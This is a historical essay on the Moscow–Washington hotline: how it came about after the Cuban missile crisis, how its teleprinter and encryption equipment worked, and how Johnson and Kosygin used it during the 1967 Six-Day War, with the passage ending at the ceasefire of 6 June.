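# The Moscow–Washington Hotline, 1963–1991: How It Was Used and What Difference It Made

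## Why Washington and Moscow set up the hotline

The Moscow–Washington hotline was a direct text link between the leaders of the United States and the Soviet Union. It opened on 30 August 1963, ten months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and both governments hoped it would lower the risk of an unintended nuclear war. Operators typed messages on teleprinters, machines that print text arriving over a wire, rather than speaking on the red telephone shown in films. In official papers it is the Direct Communications Link (DCL) or MOLINK. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, count eleven known Cold War episodes in which either side used it, the first in June 1967.

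By the early 1960s each superpower had nuclear weapons that could reach the other within minutes, which left very little time to find out whether an alarm was real. Each also armed and backed client states that it did not fully control, such as Israel, Egypt and Syria, and a war between these clients could draw in the superpowers.

### The letters of October 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy answered with a naval blockade. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then bargained largely by letters sent through embassies. A messenger carried each letter across town, and diplomats translated it and telegraphed it to the other capital.

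The markings on *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), the State Department's text of Khrushchev's letter of 26 October, show how long one such journey took. The letter reached the US embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., and the embassy dated its telegram 7 p.m. The White House had the letter at 9:15 p.m. Washington time, which was seven hours behind Moscow, so the trip took about eleven and a half hours. *Time* reported the following April that some exchanges in the crisis had taken as long as seven hours, but this letter took longer.

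The next day Khrushchev sent a second letter, *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962*, with a copy to U Thant, the acting Secretary General of the United Nations. In the first, he had suggested that the missiles could be removed if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. Now he wanted American missiles out of Turkey as well. Miller writes in *Nuclear Hotlines* that Kennedy and his advisers had to base their decisions on speculation about what Moscow intended. A faster line would have given Kennedy a way to ask which offer stood, but it would not have ended the uncertainty by itself, since Khrushchev had changed his terms and a teleprinter would only have delivered both versions sooner.

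By now both leaders were bypassing the embassies. That evening the State Department asked its Moscow embassy to get *President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26* (1962) to the highest Soviet official available, but the White House had already given the text to the Soviet embassy in Washington and to the press. Khrushchev went further and broadcast his acceptance on Radio Moscow. According to *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* (Simon and Simon, 2020), he would not wait for diplomatic channels to carry it to the president. Simon and Simon date the broadcast to 27 October, but the documents date the acceptance to the 28th. That day, the Soviet foreign minister cabled the ambassador in Washington to find Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, quickly and tell him that a favourable answer would come by radio within the day (*Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko's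 Instructions to the USSR Ambassador to the USA*, 1962).

The radio broadcast reached Washington quickly. Notes of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's meetings, in the Office of the Historian's document list for *October 28, 1962*, suggest that the heads of the American armed forces were discussing it that same day. President Kennedy replied that afternoon. In the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962), he explained that he was answering at once although the official text had not yet reached him. But the exchange was not private, and every other government could hear the terms as soon as Washington did. The leaders of the two countries with the largest nuclear arsenals had settled their most dangerous dispute through a radio station and a press release because they had no better channel.

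### From a proposal to an agreement

The idea of a direct line was older than the crisis. The Soviet Union had proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, and experts from both blocs discussed the subject in Geneva in 1958 without a conclusive result. That year the American economist Thomas Schelling, who became one of the main theorists of nuclear strategy, studied how the fear of such an attack can feed on itself in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958). In rough terms, suppose that whoever strikes first gains by it, and that Washington sees a small chance that Moscow will attack. Moscow, knowing this, has to allow for an American strike made out of fear, which gives it a reason to attack first. Washington can work that out too, so the danger grows with each round, although neither side wanted a war at the start. Schelling called this a "multiplier" effect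 and asked whether two perfectly rational players could fall victim to it.

Two years later, Schelling (1960) argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that an accident could lead to war only by pushing a frightened leader into deciding to fight. His main remedy was bombers and missiles that could survive a surprise attack, because a leader who did not have to use them in haste would have time to check the evidence. But he also saw a use for quick contact. After an accident, one side could tell the other what had happened, ask it to take no action, and make clear that it was not treating the event as an attack. The other side would then react with less alarm than if it had to guess. Schelling also worried that in the hours after a scare, with both sides on alert, whichever relaxed first would be exposed to attack, so they would need a quick way to negotiate standing down together.

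In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (autumn 1960, reprinted in 2005), Schelling argued that the superpowers had a common interest in avoiding false alarms and panic, and in not letting a third party drag them into war, however much they distrusted each other. The case for a hotline rests on that common interest, so the two governments did not have to trust each other to want one.

Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, promoted the idea publicly in an open letter to President Dwight Eisenhower and Khrushchev, asking for a telephone line open around the clock, with interpreters standing by. Accounts differ on the dates. Simon and Simon write that Schelling and Gorkin both proposed a link to American officials in 1958. Thacher (1990), in *Crisis Communications Between Superpowers*, dates the open letter to 20 March 1960 and writes that Schelling pressed the idea in 1961 on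 Henry Owen, a State Department planner, who won over the head of the planning staff. Perhaps the private proposals came first and the public campaign later. Thousands of *Parade* readers wrote letters in support, and Kennedy, Richard Nixon and Khrushchev all endorsed the proposal.

Setting up the hotline still took three years. Secretary of State Dean Rusk advised Kennedy to offer Khrushchev a telephone line at their summit in Vienna in June 1961, but nobody raised it there. Thacher describes State Department officials who did not want the president talking to Khrushchev without their knowledge, and a chairman of the Joint Chiefs who warned of Russian tricks. The John Birch Society, an anti-communist pressure group, organised a letter-writing campaign against the line.

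Both governments had formally proposed rapid communications between heads of government before the Cuban missile crisis. American negotiators included them in a draft disarmament treaty in April 1962, and Soviet negotiators added a similar provision to their own draft in July. The talks stalled because Moscow would not separate the provision from its programme for general disarmament, according to *Hot Line Agreements*, published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Kennedy did not sound impatient either. When a reporter at *The President's News Conference* of 23 July 1962 asked about progress on a direct telephone line for emergencies, Kennedy replied that communications were not the problem at present: "We understand each other, but we differ." During the crisis three months later, he had to wait for Khrushchev's letters to arrive.

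On 12 December 1962, after the crisis, the United States gave the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, the United Nations forum in Geneva, a working paper on reducing the risk of war by accident, miscalculation or failure of communication. Governments could adopt the proposed measures singly or together, so the link could now be agreed on its own. The Soviet Union accepted it on 5 April 1963. Negotiators held nineteen sessions between 6 May and 20 June and chose written messages over a telegraph circuit instead of a telephone, partly because they feared the harm that heated words might do. On 20 June Charles Stelle and Semyon Tsarapkin signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) establishing the link. It was the first bilateral arms control agreement between the two countries. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward". The line went into service on 30 August, although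 Thacher gives the 31st.

In the memorandum, each government agreed to keep the link working on its own territory and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. The link was for use "in time of emergency", a term the memorandum did not define. The American working paper had given the example of a military crisis that directly threatened one of the two states and moved too fast for normal consultation. It proposed reserving the link for emergencies as a general rule, but treated an advance list of every qualifying situation as unnecessary. In practice, each leader could decide what was urgent enough to justify using the link.

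### Preventing, limiting and ending a war

Officials talked mostly about preventing dangerous misunderstandings. In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, Kennedy presented the line as a guard against delays and misreadings of the other side's actions in a crisis. The working paper had described the danger that one government would mistake an accident or an unauthorised act for a deliberate one and respond quickly and out of all proportion. A fast link would allow the other government to explain what had happened.

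It was less certain that the other side would believe an explanation. CIA analysts considered this problem in *Implications of a Direct Telephone Link Between the Kremlin and the White House*, a draft memorandum written for the agency's director in April 1961. If American radar showed a possible Soviet attack, they reasoned, asking Khrushchev about it would be useless because his denial would be worth nothing. The president could instead tell him what the Americans suspected and which precautions they were taking, such as getting bombers into the air. Khrushchev might then recall an attack if one was under way, and if not, he would probably see the American alert as defensive. Either way, both sides would have gone on alert, whereas without the call one of them might have struck first in panic.

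The analysts also considered what would happen if a single missile or bomber escaped control. They thought the other side would probably believe a warning in this case, because a country planning a surprise attack would not launch just one weapon and telephone its target.

Their doubts still look sound. They expected that in most alarms a leader would have no explanation ready and could offer only general assurances of peaceful intent, which the other side would also expect from a government launching a surprise attack. They also saw that governments in a crisis often keep their intentions vague on purpose to make the opponent cautious. A direct line could make matters worse by letting one leader demand clarity that the other had good reason to withhold. Khrushchev might also use the line to apply pressure by calling every time an American reconnaissance aircraft flew near Soviet territory.

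Strategists also saw two uses for the hotline if prevention failed. The first was to help keep a nuclear war limited, which might be possible only if each side knew which limits the other was observing. Miller quotes Schelling on how hard it is for enemies to negotiate such limits once they are fighting. The second was to let the two governments talk so that they could stop a war that had begun by mistake. The equipment was poorly suited to these uses. Miller cites the strategist Desmond Ball, who judged in 1991 that the link would not survive a full nuclear exchange.

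The line had some value apart from the messages sent over it. By agreeing to it, each government acknowledged that the other also wanted to avoid an accidental war. Scholars therefore class it as a confidence-building measure, an agreed practice that lowers the risk of war by misunderstanding without limiting weapons. The line also offered prestige. The CIA analysts expected Khrushchev to like the idea for the standing it would give him and his country, and they expected China and Charles de Gaulle's France to resent it. Britain tried to become a third partner, according to Clingendael's *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy* (2006).

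### Three kinds of influence

To say that the hotline "worked" can mean at least three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

The strongest claim for the hotline is that it prevented escalation, meaning a step that brings the superpowers closer to fighting each other, such as an alert, a deployment or an intervention. This claim depends on what would have happened without the line, so a crisis that ended peacefully after an exchange of messages does not prove it. The fighting may have been ending anyway, or an ambassador may have delivered the same words an hour earlier. Good evidence would be a record of a leader who was preparing to escalate, received a message before making a final decision, and held back because of it.

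A message reassured if it changed what the other side believed about the sender's intentions. Evidence of this has to come from the recipient's side, such as minutes, a memoir or an intelligence assessment from the time. The sender's intent to reassure is not enough, for the reason the CIA analysts gave. A message would presumably reassure more when the recipient could check it, for instance against the movements of ships that its own forces were watching.

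Using the hotline was a signal if it conveyed something beyond the words of the message. Scholars have read urgency, emphasis and goodwill into the choice of channel, and Simon and Simon, in their 2020 article, add an invitation to trust. They also point out that by the late 1960s both countries' regular diplomatic channels were as fast as the hotline or faster. This makes signalling easier to test, because speed cannot explain why a leader with a route at least as quick still chose the hotline. The signal also depended on the recipient noticing that choice, and it could be hostile. A threat sent over the hotline could convey resolve and make the other side stop without reassuring anyone.

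For all three, American files are more open than Soviet ones, and Simon and Simon concede that they often had to judge Soviet behaviour through Western sources. It is therefore much easier to establish how a message from Moscow affected opinion in the White House than how an American reply affected opinion in the Kremlin.

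## How a hotline message was sent and answered

In Washington the hotline ended in a room of teleprinters and cipher machines in the Pentagon basement, and all messages arrived as print. According to Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline*, a placard at the Jimmy Carter Library in Atlanta wrongly links a red telephone on display there to the hotline. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a history of the equipment, suggests that some writers believe the hotline gained a telephone in the 1970s because a 1971 agreement to modernise it specified "telephone band-width" circuits. Leaders have been able to speak over a separate direct voice link since 1990.

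### The equipment

In July 1963 the diplomat Averell Harriman's plane carried four American teleprinters to Moscow. Four Soviet machines with Cyrillic keys, made in East Germany, reached Washington in August. Each capital now had machines for both alphabets, so each government could write in its own language and leave the translation to the recipient. On the opening day Washington sent the sentence about the quick brown fox, which uses every letter of the alphabet, followed by the ten digits. Moscow replied with a poetic description of the city's sunset.

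The cable ran from Washington under the Atlantic to London, then through Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. Both sides could send at the same time. A radio circuit through Tangier, Morocco, carried the operators' service messages and served as a backup. A bulldozer driver near Copenhagen once cut the cable by accident, and so did a Finnish farmer with a plough. Operators tested both circuits every day, according to Crypto Museum. Apart from these tests, the two governments used the line only for New Year's greetings until June 1967, according to The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*.

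Neither government wanted to show the other its secret encryption methods, so they settled on a Norwegian machine, the ETCRRM II, which was sold commercially for about $1,000. It encrypted messages using one-time paper tapes of random pulses. A teleprinter represents each character as five on-or-off pulses, which can be written as ones and zeros. For each character, the cipher machine read five pulses from the tape and compared the two sets position by position. It sent a one where they differed and a zero where they matched. If the character was 10110 and the tape had 01100, the machine sent 11010. In the other capital, a machine with an identical tape made the same comparison and turned 11010 back into 10110.

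Operators destroyed the tape after use. An eavesdropper without it could learn nothing from the signal except the message's length, because for any text of that length, some tape would have produced the same signal. This protection holds only if the tape is truly random, stays secret and is never reused.

Each country made the tapes used to encrypt its own outgoing messages and sent them by courier to its embassy in the other capital, whose staff took them to the terminal there. The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the American government, supplied the American tapes.

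### From the draft to the reader

During the Six-Day War of June 1967 between Israel and its Arab neighbours, American messages went through "drafts, redrafts, and more redrafts", recalled McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser whom President Lyndon Johnson had called back to help. Dean Rusk wrote much of the text and Johnson watched the wording carefully, according to Bundy's account in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, a reprint of State Department records. Once Johnson had approved a message, operators typed it in English, and a printer in Moscow produced the English text for Soviet officials to translate.

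Much less is known about drafting in Moscow. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, was in session throughout the war, so Simon and Simon assume that its members worked out most or all of the Soviet messages together. Even the location of the terminal is uncertain. Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, once told American journalists that it was in the party's headquarters, across Red Square from the Kremlin. Simon and Simon write that in June 1967 it was in the basement of a new government communications centre. Civilians ran it, while the American terminal had military crews.

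In the Pentagon, two-man teams worked eight-hour shifts, each under an officer who was also a translator. When a real message arrived, the crew locked the doors and came under the direct command of the president. A translator first translated the Russian into English as he read it. A rough written translation followed, and later an official one.

President Ronald Reagan set the later rules in *National Security Decision Directive Number 186* (1985). Only the president or someone he had named could authorize a message, and a two-man rule guarded against sending one by mistake. Staff had to deliver the translation of an incoming message to the White House by the fastest secure means and forward the Russian text as quickly as possible.

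Johnson's advisers had already needed the Russian text in 1967. When a threatening message arrived on 10 June, Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, was at the White House and checked its most serious phrase against the original. In 1968, Nathaniel Davis, a White House aide, recorded Thompson's memories of these exchanges in *Memorandum of Conversation*.

### Seventy-two minutes on 5 June 1967

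The first substantive message came on the morning the war began, when Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, asked Washington to help stop the fighting. Typed notes on the American and Russian copies, and on Johnson's *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (1967), give the time of almost every step.

| Step | Washington time | Minutes after the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow transmits the message | 7:47 a.m. | |
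| The American terminal receives it | 7:59 | 12 |
| A translator renders it at sight | 8:05 | 6 |
| Johnson receives it | 8:15 | 10 |
| Johnson approves a reply | 8:47 | 32 |
| The American terminal transmits the reply | 8:57 | 10 |
| Moscow receives it | 8:59 | 2 |

Transmission took 14 of the 72 minutes, and people accounted for the rest. Even the first twelve minutes are hard to explain by the speed of the machines, since Kosygin's message comes to fewer than a hundred words in English and the teleprinters could print about 66 words a minute. The operators probably spent most of that time on a preliminary question. The Russian text opens with a question about whether Johnson is standing by the machine, and Thompson remembered that the Soviets asked more than once when Johnson would be there.

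The message also seems to have reached American officials in pieces. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, telephoned Johnson about it at 7:57, two minutes before the logged time of receipt, and read out only its opening sentence and the question about the room. The logged time may therefore be when the last words arrived.

Johnson, Rusk and McNamara then had to get to the Situation Room, the White House's crisis centre. While they gathered, staff used the hotline to send a copy of a telegram that Rusk had addressed to the Soviet foreign minister earlier that morning. It left at 8:15 and Moscow logged it at 8:33, so transmission took eighteen minutes. The longest step was the half hour Johnson and his advisers took to decide on their answer.

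The Americans did not wait for an official translation. A rough one was ready at 8:30 and the official one at 10:08, more than an hour after Moscow had received Johnson's reply. The early versions were usable but imprecise. McNamara had read to Johnson that the great powers had a responsibility "to attempt to end" the conflict, while in the official translation they were to secure its "immediate cessation", a stronger demand. The difference seems to have had no effect that morning, but a leader who replies before the official translation is ready may be relying on an inaccurate version of the message.

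Some later exchanges went faster. According to the source notes in the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*, a Soviet message on the evening of 6 June reached Johnson eight minutes after Moscow sent it. Johnson approved an answer at 7:45 p.m., but the American terminal did not transmit it until 8:23. On 10 June, the most dangerous day of the war, the same notes show a complete exchange in 28 minutes. Moscow transmitted its message at 11:31 a.m. and had Johnson's answer at 11:59. By then the advisers had spent the morning together on the same subject.

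### McNamara and the White House terminal

McNamara later gave a livelier account of the first message in an interview that George Washington University has put online. He recalled that the general on duty telephoned him at about 7:15 a.m. to report that Kosygin was on the hotline. McNamara asked why the general was calling him, and learned for the first time that the line ended in the Pentagon. He told the general to spend a few thousand dollars of the defence budget on extending it to the White House, and then made an Air Force sergeant wake the president. Histories of the equipment repeat the part about the extension.

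Records from 1967 contradict much of this. Moscow had sent nothing by 7:15. Johnson had been up for hours, according to the Johnson Library's notes to Kosygin's *Original hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ, 6/5/67, 7.47 AM* (1967). Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, had telephoned him about the war at 4:35, and Rusk had discussed a draft telegram with him at 5:09. In a surviving recording of McNamara's own call, he tells Johnson that the Pentagon has a receiving station and that "you also have a hook-up over in the Situation Room".

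So the White House had some connection by 7:57. Technicians could have improvised it in the ten minutes after Moscow began transmitting, but it seems more likely that it was already there. McNamara may still have been surprised to find the main terminal in the Pentagon, and may have ordered a better connection to the White House. Engineers later installed a proper terminal in the basement of the East Wing, where staff sent messages to the Situation Room by pneumatic tube. Maranzani, writing for History.com, dates a White House terminal to 1978. If that is right, the 1967 connection was something simpler.

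### Why the governments chose text

The negotiators avoided a telephone partly because they feared heated words. A caller also expects an answer at once, so the interpreter has to translate and the leader has to respond without time to reconsider. A written message gives both of them time to think and leaves a record to check. Also, engineers in the 1960s could hardly encrypt speech well enough for heads of government. Better methods appeared in the mid-1970s, but they were national secrets that neither superpower would share.

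Written messages could also be misunderstood. On 5 June the American operators asked their Moscow counterparts how to address the premier and were told "Comrade Kosygin". An early American message went out with that heading. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador to Washington, was at the Moscow end of the line that day. He later told Thompson that he had been startled, and that the Soviets had wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them. Dobrynin guessed what had happened. In a conversation, Johnson's tone would probably have quickly made clear that he wasn't mocking them, but the readers in Moscow had only the printed text.

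Simon and Simon see a disadvantage even in a teleprinter's speed. Leaders could read a message and answer it before ambassadors and intelligence officers had gathered and reported the information they needed. The negotiators had hoped that writing would slow leaders down, but it slowed them by only minutes, and a useful report from an embassy might take hours.

### Satellites, fax machines and a second channel

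In 1971 Soviet and American negotiators in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks also discussed the hotline and the danger of nuclear accidents, and the two governments signed an agreement on each subject on 30 September. The hotline agreement added two satellite circuits, an American one through the Intelsat system and a Soviet one through Molniya satellites, and allowed each country several terminals.

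The 1963 memorandum had never defined an emergency. According to Miller, the accidents agreement specified some of the circumstances in which the governments would use the hotline. They were to give notice of military activities, such as missile launches, that the other side might misunderstand.

Satellite service did not begin until January 1978. The Molniya satellites travelled on long elliptical orbits, so the American ground station at Fort Detrick in Maryland had to switch from one to the next every four hours. The Soviets built an extra Intelsat station near Lvov, in western Ukraine, because of severe winters. Once the satellites were working, the governments closed the radio circuit and kept the cable as a backup.

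In May 1983, after a study that Congress had required, Reagan proposed adding facsimile machines to the hotline. The two governments agreed to this on 17 July 1984. Technicians had installed the machines by the summer of 1985, and the Federation of American Scientists dates the service to 1986. The teleprinters stayed in use alongside them until 1988. A fax machine of the agreed standard could send a page in 6 to 15 seconds, while a teleprinter at 66 words a minute would have needed about four and a half minutes to send a 300-word page.

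Judging by the message times of 5 June 1967, the fax machines saved little time, because transmission was already a small part of the delay. Their greater benefit was that leaders could send maps, photographs and handwriting. A map can show where troops have stopped more clearly than a paragraph can. In 1986 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev used the hotline to send Reagan a thirteen-page handwritten letter.

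Under Reagan's directive of September 1985, the modernised link was for the use of the president and anyone the president designated. The Pentagon kept the main terminal, and its crews also ran an alternate one at Raven Rock, a military command centre inside a mountain. The White House terminal could lock out the others, presumably so that a president could write to Moscow without the Pentagon reading the messages. Only the president could decide to tell the public that the hotline had been used, which may help to explain why so little is known about its later messages.

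Routine business went through other channels. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices that exchange information about nuclear arsenals to build confidence. They opened in April 1988 with their own link, which resembled the hotline, and the State Department was responsible for the American centre. The separate link let officials send regular notices without occupying the leaders' line or making an ordinary notice look like a crisis. A later White House review of communications with Moscow listed the centres' network separately from the hotline.

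### Whether it would survive a nuclear war

The engineers never made the hotline safe from nuclear attack. According to FAS, worries about its survival had contributed to the 1971 satellite agreement. Five years after the satellites entered service, a Harvard University group quoted by Miller still doubted that the link would outlast "any but the most limited nuclear exchange". Desmond Ball shared that doubt and added in 1991 that the link had not been designed to work in a war.

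Leaders could count on the hotline before a nuclear war, and perhaps after a single accidental explosion far from either capital, but not to negotiate an end to a large exchange. Satellite circuits could not be cut by a farmer's plough, but their signals had to come down at one of a few ground stations. The main American terminal was in the Pentagon, an obvious target. Raven Rock gave the Americans a second place from which to send and receive, and Reagan's directive required a link that would work "under all conditions including crisis situations". But the main improvement after the Harvard warning was the fax service, which did nothing to protect the stations.

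### How the hotline lost its lead in speed

In June 1967 the hotline was still clearly faster than the regular channels. Rusk's telegram to the Soviet foreign minister left Washington at 5:25 a.m. on June 5. The American embassy delivered it, and its report of the minister's answer reached the State Department at 9:34 and the White House at 9:55. The exchange took four and a half hours, compared with 72 minutes for Kosygin's hotline message and Johnson's reply. Even so, the telegram exchange was much faster than embassy communications during the Cuban crisis.

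Soviet diplomats had more trouble keeping up. On 6 June, with ceasefire talks under way at the United Nations, a deputy foreign minister in Moscow telephoned the Soviet mission in New York on an open line to say that new instructions were coming. Simon and Simon call this extraordinary, since anyone might have been listening. Hotline messages could be sent quickly without giving up secrecy as he had.

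Simon and Simon's later article, *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*, dates the end of the hotline's lead to the late 1960s. That would put the change soon after the Six-Day War, though it may not have been complete. Under American instructions from 1977 (National Security Archive), the hotline was still the normal choice for rapid notification, and the State Department's circuits were for situations in which time was not a factor.

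The times of 5 June suggest how the gap in speed between the hotline and the embassies could still close. Once an embassy's telegram also crossed the Atlantic in minutes, most of the remaining delay came from translating, deliberating and approving, which officials had to do on either route. An ambassador still needed time to reach the right person, but a leader no longer gained hours by using the hotline, so those who still chose it must have had reasons besides speed.

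## Contact, reassurance and threat in the Six-Day War, June 1967

Israel fought Egypt, Jordan and Syria from 5 to 10 June 1967 and defeated all three. The Soviet Union armed Egypt and Syria, and the United States backed Israel. The crisis began on 12 May, when the Soviet leadership gave Egypt false information that Israeli troops were massing on the Syrian border, according to Simon and Simon. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, expelled United Nations (UN) troops from the Sinai Peninsula, replaced them with his own and closed the Straits of Tiran, Israel's outlet to the Red Sea. Israel regarded the closure as an act of war and attacked on the morning of 5 June. It destroyed the Egyptian air force within hours, then took the Sinai, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank and the Golan Heights.

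Johnson and Kosygin exchanged 19 hotline messages during the war. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* gives a total of 20, presumably because it includes the copy of Rusk's telegram to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko.

| Date | From Kosygin | From Johnson | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | 1 | 1 | First contact and an appeal to stop the war |
| 6 June | 2 | 2 | Terms of a ceasefire; the charge that American aircraft had taken part |
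| 7 June | 1 | 1 | Compliance with the ceasefire |
| 8 June | 2 | 3 | Israeli withdrawal; the attack on the USS *Liberty* |
| 9 June | 0 | 0 | |
| 10 June | 3 | 3 | The Soviet threat over Syria |

Moscow began every exchange except the one about the *Liberty*, an American ship that Israeli forces attacked on 8 June. The messages were short. Simon and Simon calculate that the Soviet ones averaged 99 words in Russian and the American ones 167 words in English.

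The State Department published the texts in 2004 in *Foreign Relations of the United States* (FRUS), its series of declassified documents. The same volume includes military orders from those days, such as Martin's *Telegram From the Commander of the Sixth Fleet* (1967), so readers can compare what Johnson told Kosygin with what American forces were doing. Until then, the public had to rely on accounts like the *Reader's Digest* article described in JTA's *'Reader's Digest' Reports Kosygin Hot Line Pressure on Lbj During Six-day War* (1968). That article drew on interviews with participants and said the leaders used the line five times. They wrote to each other on five days, so the figure may be a count of days. The article also said that Moscow had indicated it was prepared to risk nuclear war. Kosygin did threaten military action on 10 June, but he did not mention nuclear weapons.

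### Three weeks of silence

Johnson and Kosygin did not use the hotline between 12 May and 4 June, although the crisis was getting worse. They wrote to each other and to other governments through regular channels instead. In a letter of 26 May, included in Kosygin and Eshkol's *The Six-Day War* (1967), Kosygin urged Levi Eshkol, the Israeli prime minister, to do everything he could to avoid a war. The next day he wrote to Johnson in a harsher tone, suggesting that the United States was complicit in Israel's actions and warning that Soviet restraint would end if Arab interests suffered. On 28 May Johnson asked Kosygin to act in parallel with him to prevent a war, and Rusk asked Gromyko for joint action, but neither received an answer.

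Soviet officials were no more helpful elsewhere. In Washington, Boris Sedov, a KGB officer at the embassy, told the State Department official Raymond Garthoff that the Soviet Union would enter the conflict if the United States intervened. In New York, the Soviet ambassador to the UN, Nikolai Fedorenko, questioned whether the Security Council needed to meet.

Historians disagree about what Moscow wanted. Those whom Simon and Simon call traditionalists think the Soviet leaders worked for peace throughout the crisis, while revisionists think Moscow set out to create a confrontation and give the Arab states limited military support. Others take a middle position, that Moscow stirred up tension for its own advantage and then lost control of events. Simon and Simon argue that the unused hotline fits the revisionist view, because a government trying to prevent a war would have used every channel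 it had.

This inference seems weak. Johnson did not use the hotline either, even when he asked for Soviet help on 28 May, and nobody takes this as a sign that he wanted war. Both leaders may have been saving the line for an emergency, as the 1963 memorandum envisaged, and may have thought that a blockade without shooting did not yet qualify. A faster channel would not have solved the problem, because Kosygin had Johnson's proposal and left it unanswered for a week.

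### First contact, 5 June

Washington wrote first, through regular channels. In his early-morning telegram, Rusk told Gromyko that the United States was "astonished and dismayed" by the reports of heavy fighting and wanted the Security Council to end it quickly. He thought it better to write to Moscow before he knew who had started the war. Israel claimed that Egyptian tanks had advanced, but Rusk told Johnson by telephone that the Israelis had probably begun it, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's reprint of the records. The Soviet leaders had reason to suspect that Washington had known of the attack beforehand, and the telegram gave them an early denial.

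Kosygin's first hotline message came just over two hours later and did not mention the telegram. He appealed for an end to the fighting and asked the United States to "exert appropriate influence on the Government of Israel", but did not say what the Soviet Union would do. Johnson replied that he had already appealed to all the governments concerned and would use all his influence to stop the fighting. He also pointed Kosygin to the Security Council, which was to meet within the hour.

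The revisionist historians Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez argue that Soviet officials drafted Kosygin's message before the war began, and Simon and Simon largely accept this. Kosygin had inspected the hotline equipment before the war and said that it might soon be needed. Soviet intelligence had detailed information about when the fighting would start. Officials in Moscow often wrote statements several days ahead, and on 5 June Soviet media broadcast reports written before the first shots. Kosygin's message mentioned only fighting between Israel and Egypt, although Jordan and Syria had been at war for hours by the time he sent it. Simon and Simon add that the message would have been just as useful if an ambassador had delivered it a few hours later. They suspect that Moscow was stalling because it believed the Arab states could win a longer war.

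Most of this evidence has a more innocent explanation. A premier might well inspect his emergency equipment after three weeks of crisis. Simon and Simon concede that Moscow may not have known how far the war had spread. The Politburo had been in emergency session since noon, Moscow time, and could easily have written such a short message there. Fedorenko's instructions are harder to explain, because a government that urgently wanted a ceasefire would have told its UN ambassador to get one. He received no new instructions when the war began, and those that reached him during the following night were still, in effect, to wait and see.

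Even so, a message prepared in advance could be sincere, since a government that expected a war might also prepare an appeal to stop it. Such a message could also reassure its readers, whatever its purpose. Near the end of the war, CIA analysts wrote that the Soviets had made contact quickly to declare their interest in peace and, implicitly, to reassure Johnson that they planned no confrontation. Johnson saw their memorandum, which is printed in the FRUS volume. It is evidence of how the American side interpreted the contact, although the analysts had by then watched Soviet behaviour for several days and did not rely on the first message alone.

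### Bargaining over a ceasefire, 6 June

On the evening of 5 June in New York, the American ambassador to the UN, Arthur Goldberg, gave Fedorenko a draft resolution. It called for an immediate ceasefire and a prompt withdrawal behind the armistice lines that had separated Israel from its neighbours since 1949. It also called on governments to refrain from acts of force "regardless of their nature", wording broad enough to cover Egypt's blockade of the Straits of Tiran. The two men reached an impasse at about 10 p.m., and Fedorenko asked for a break to consult Moscow.

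By then it was early morning in Moscow and the Politburo's members had gone to bed. They had already decided what Kosygin would write to Johnson, but about ten hours passed before the message went out. At noon in Moscow, the deputy foreign minister, Vasili Kuznetsov, spoke to an American diplomat as if Kosygin had sent it during the night. Simon and Simon speculate that Soviet officials may not have wanted to let the Americans see their position late in the evening, or that the bureaucracy may simply have been slow.

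Kosygin's message reached Washington around dawn on 6 June. He wrote that the fighting was spreading and called for an immediate ceasefire and a withdrawal behind the armistice lines. Johnson's advisers met at 6:40 a.m., and his answer, the *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, left at 10:21. In it he recommended Goldberg's draft and quoted its main paragraph. He also wrote that Nasser's blockade of the straits "runs squarely into a commitment" that Washington had made while helping Egypt. In 1957 President Eisenhower had committed the United States to free passage through the straits while persuading Israel to leave the Sinai.

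The two leaders' stated positions were now close. Both wanted a ceasefire and a withdrawal, and they differed mainly over the blockade. But governments would agree on a text in the Security Council, and Soviet instructions were slow to reach New York. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat there who later defected, recalled in Time's extract from his memoirs, *Breaking with Moscow*, that the mission received a call in mid-morning, on an open telephone line, announcing new orders. Gromyko told Fedorenko to accept Goldberg's proposal or, if that was no longer possible, a simple ceasefire as a first step. He was to do so "even if the Arab countries do not agree".

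By the time Fedorenko found Goldberg, the offer was no longer available. Israel was winning quickly, and the Americans now wanted a ceasefire without a withdrawal. In a note to the president that afternoon, which the State Department quotes, Walt Rostow wrote that if the Israelis moved fast enough and the Soviets became worried enough, Washington could use the positions on the ground to negotiate a lasting peace instead of a return to the old lines. Fedorenko agreed to the simple ceasefire at about 5:15 p.m., and the Security Council adopted it unanimously.

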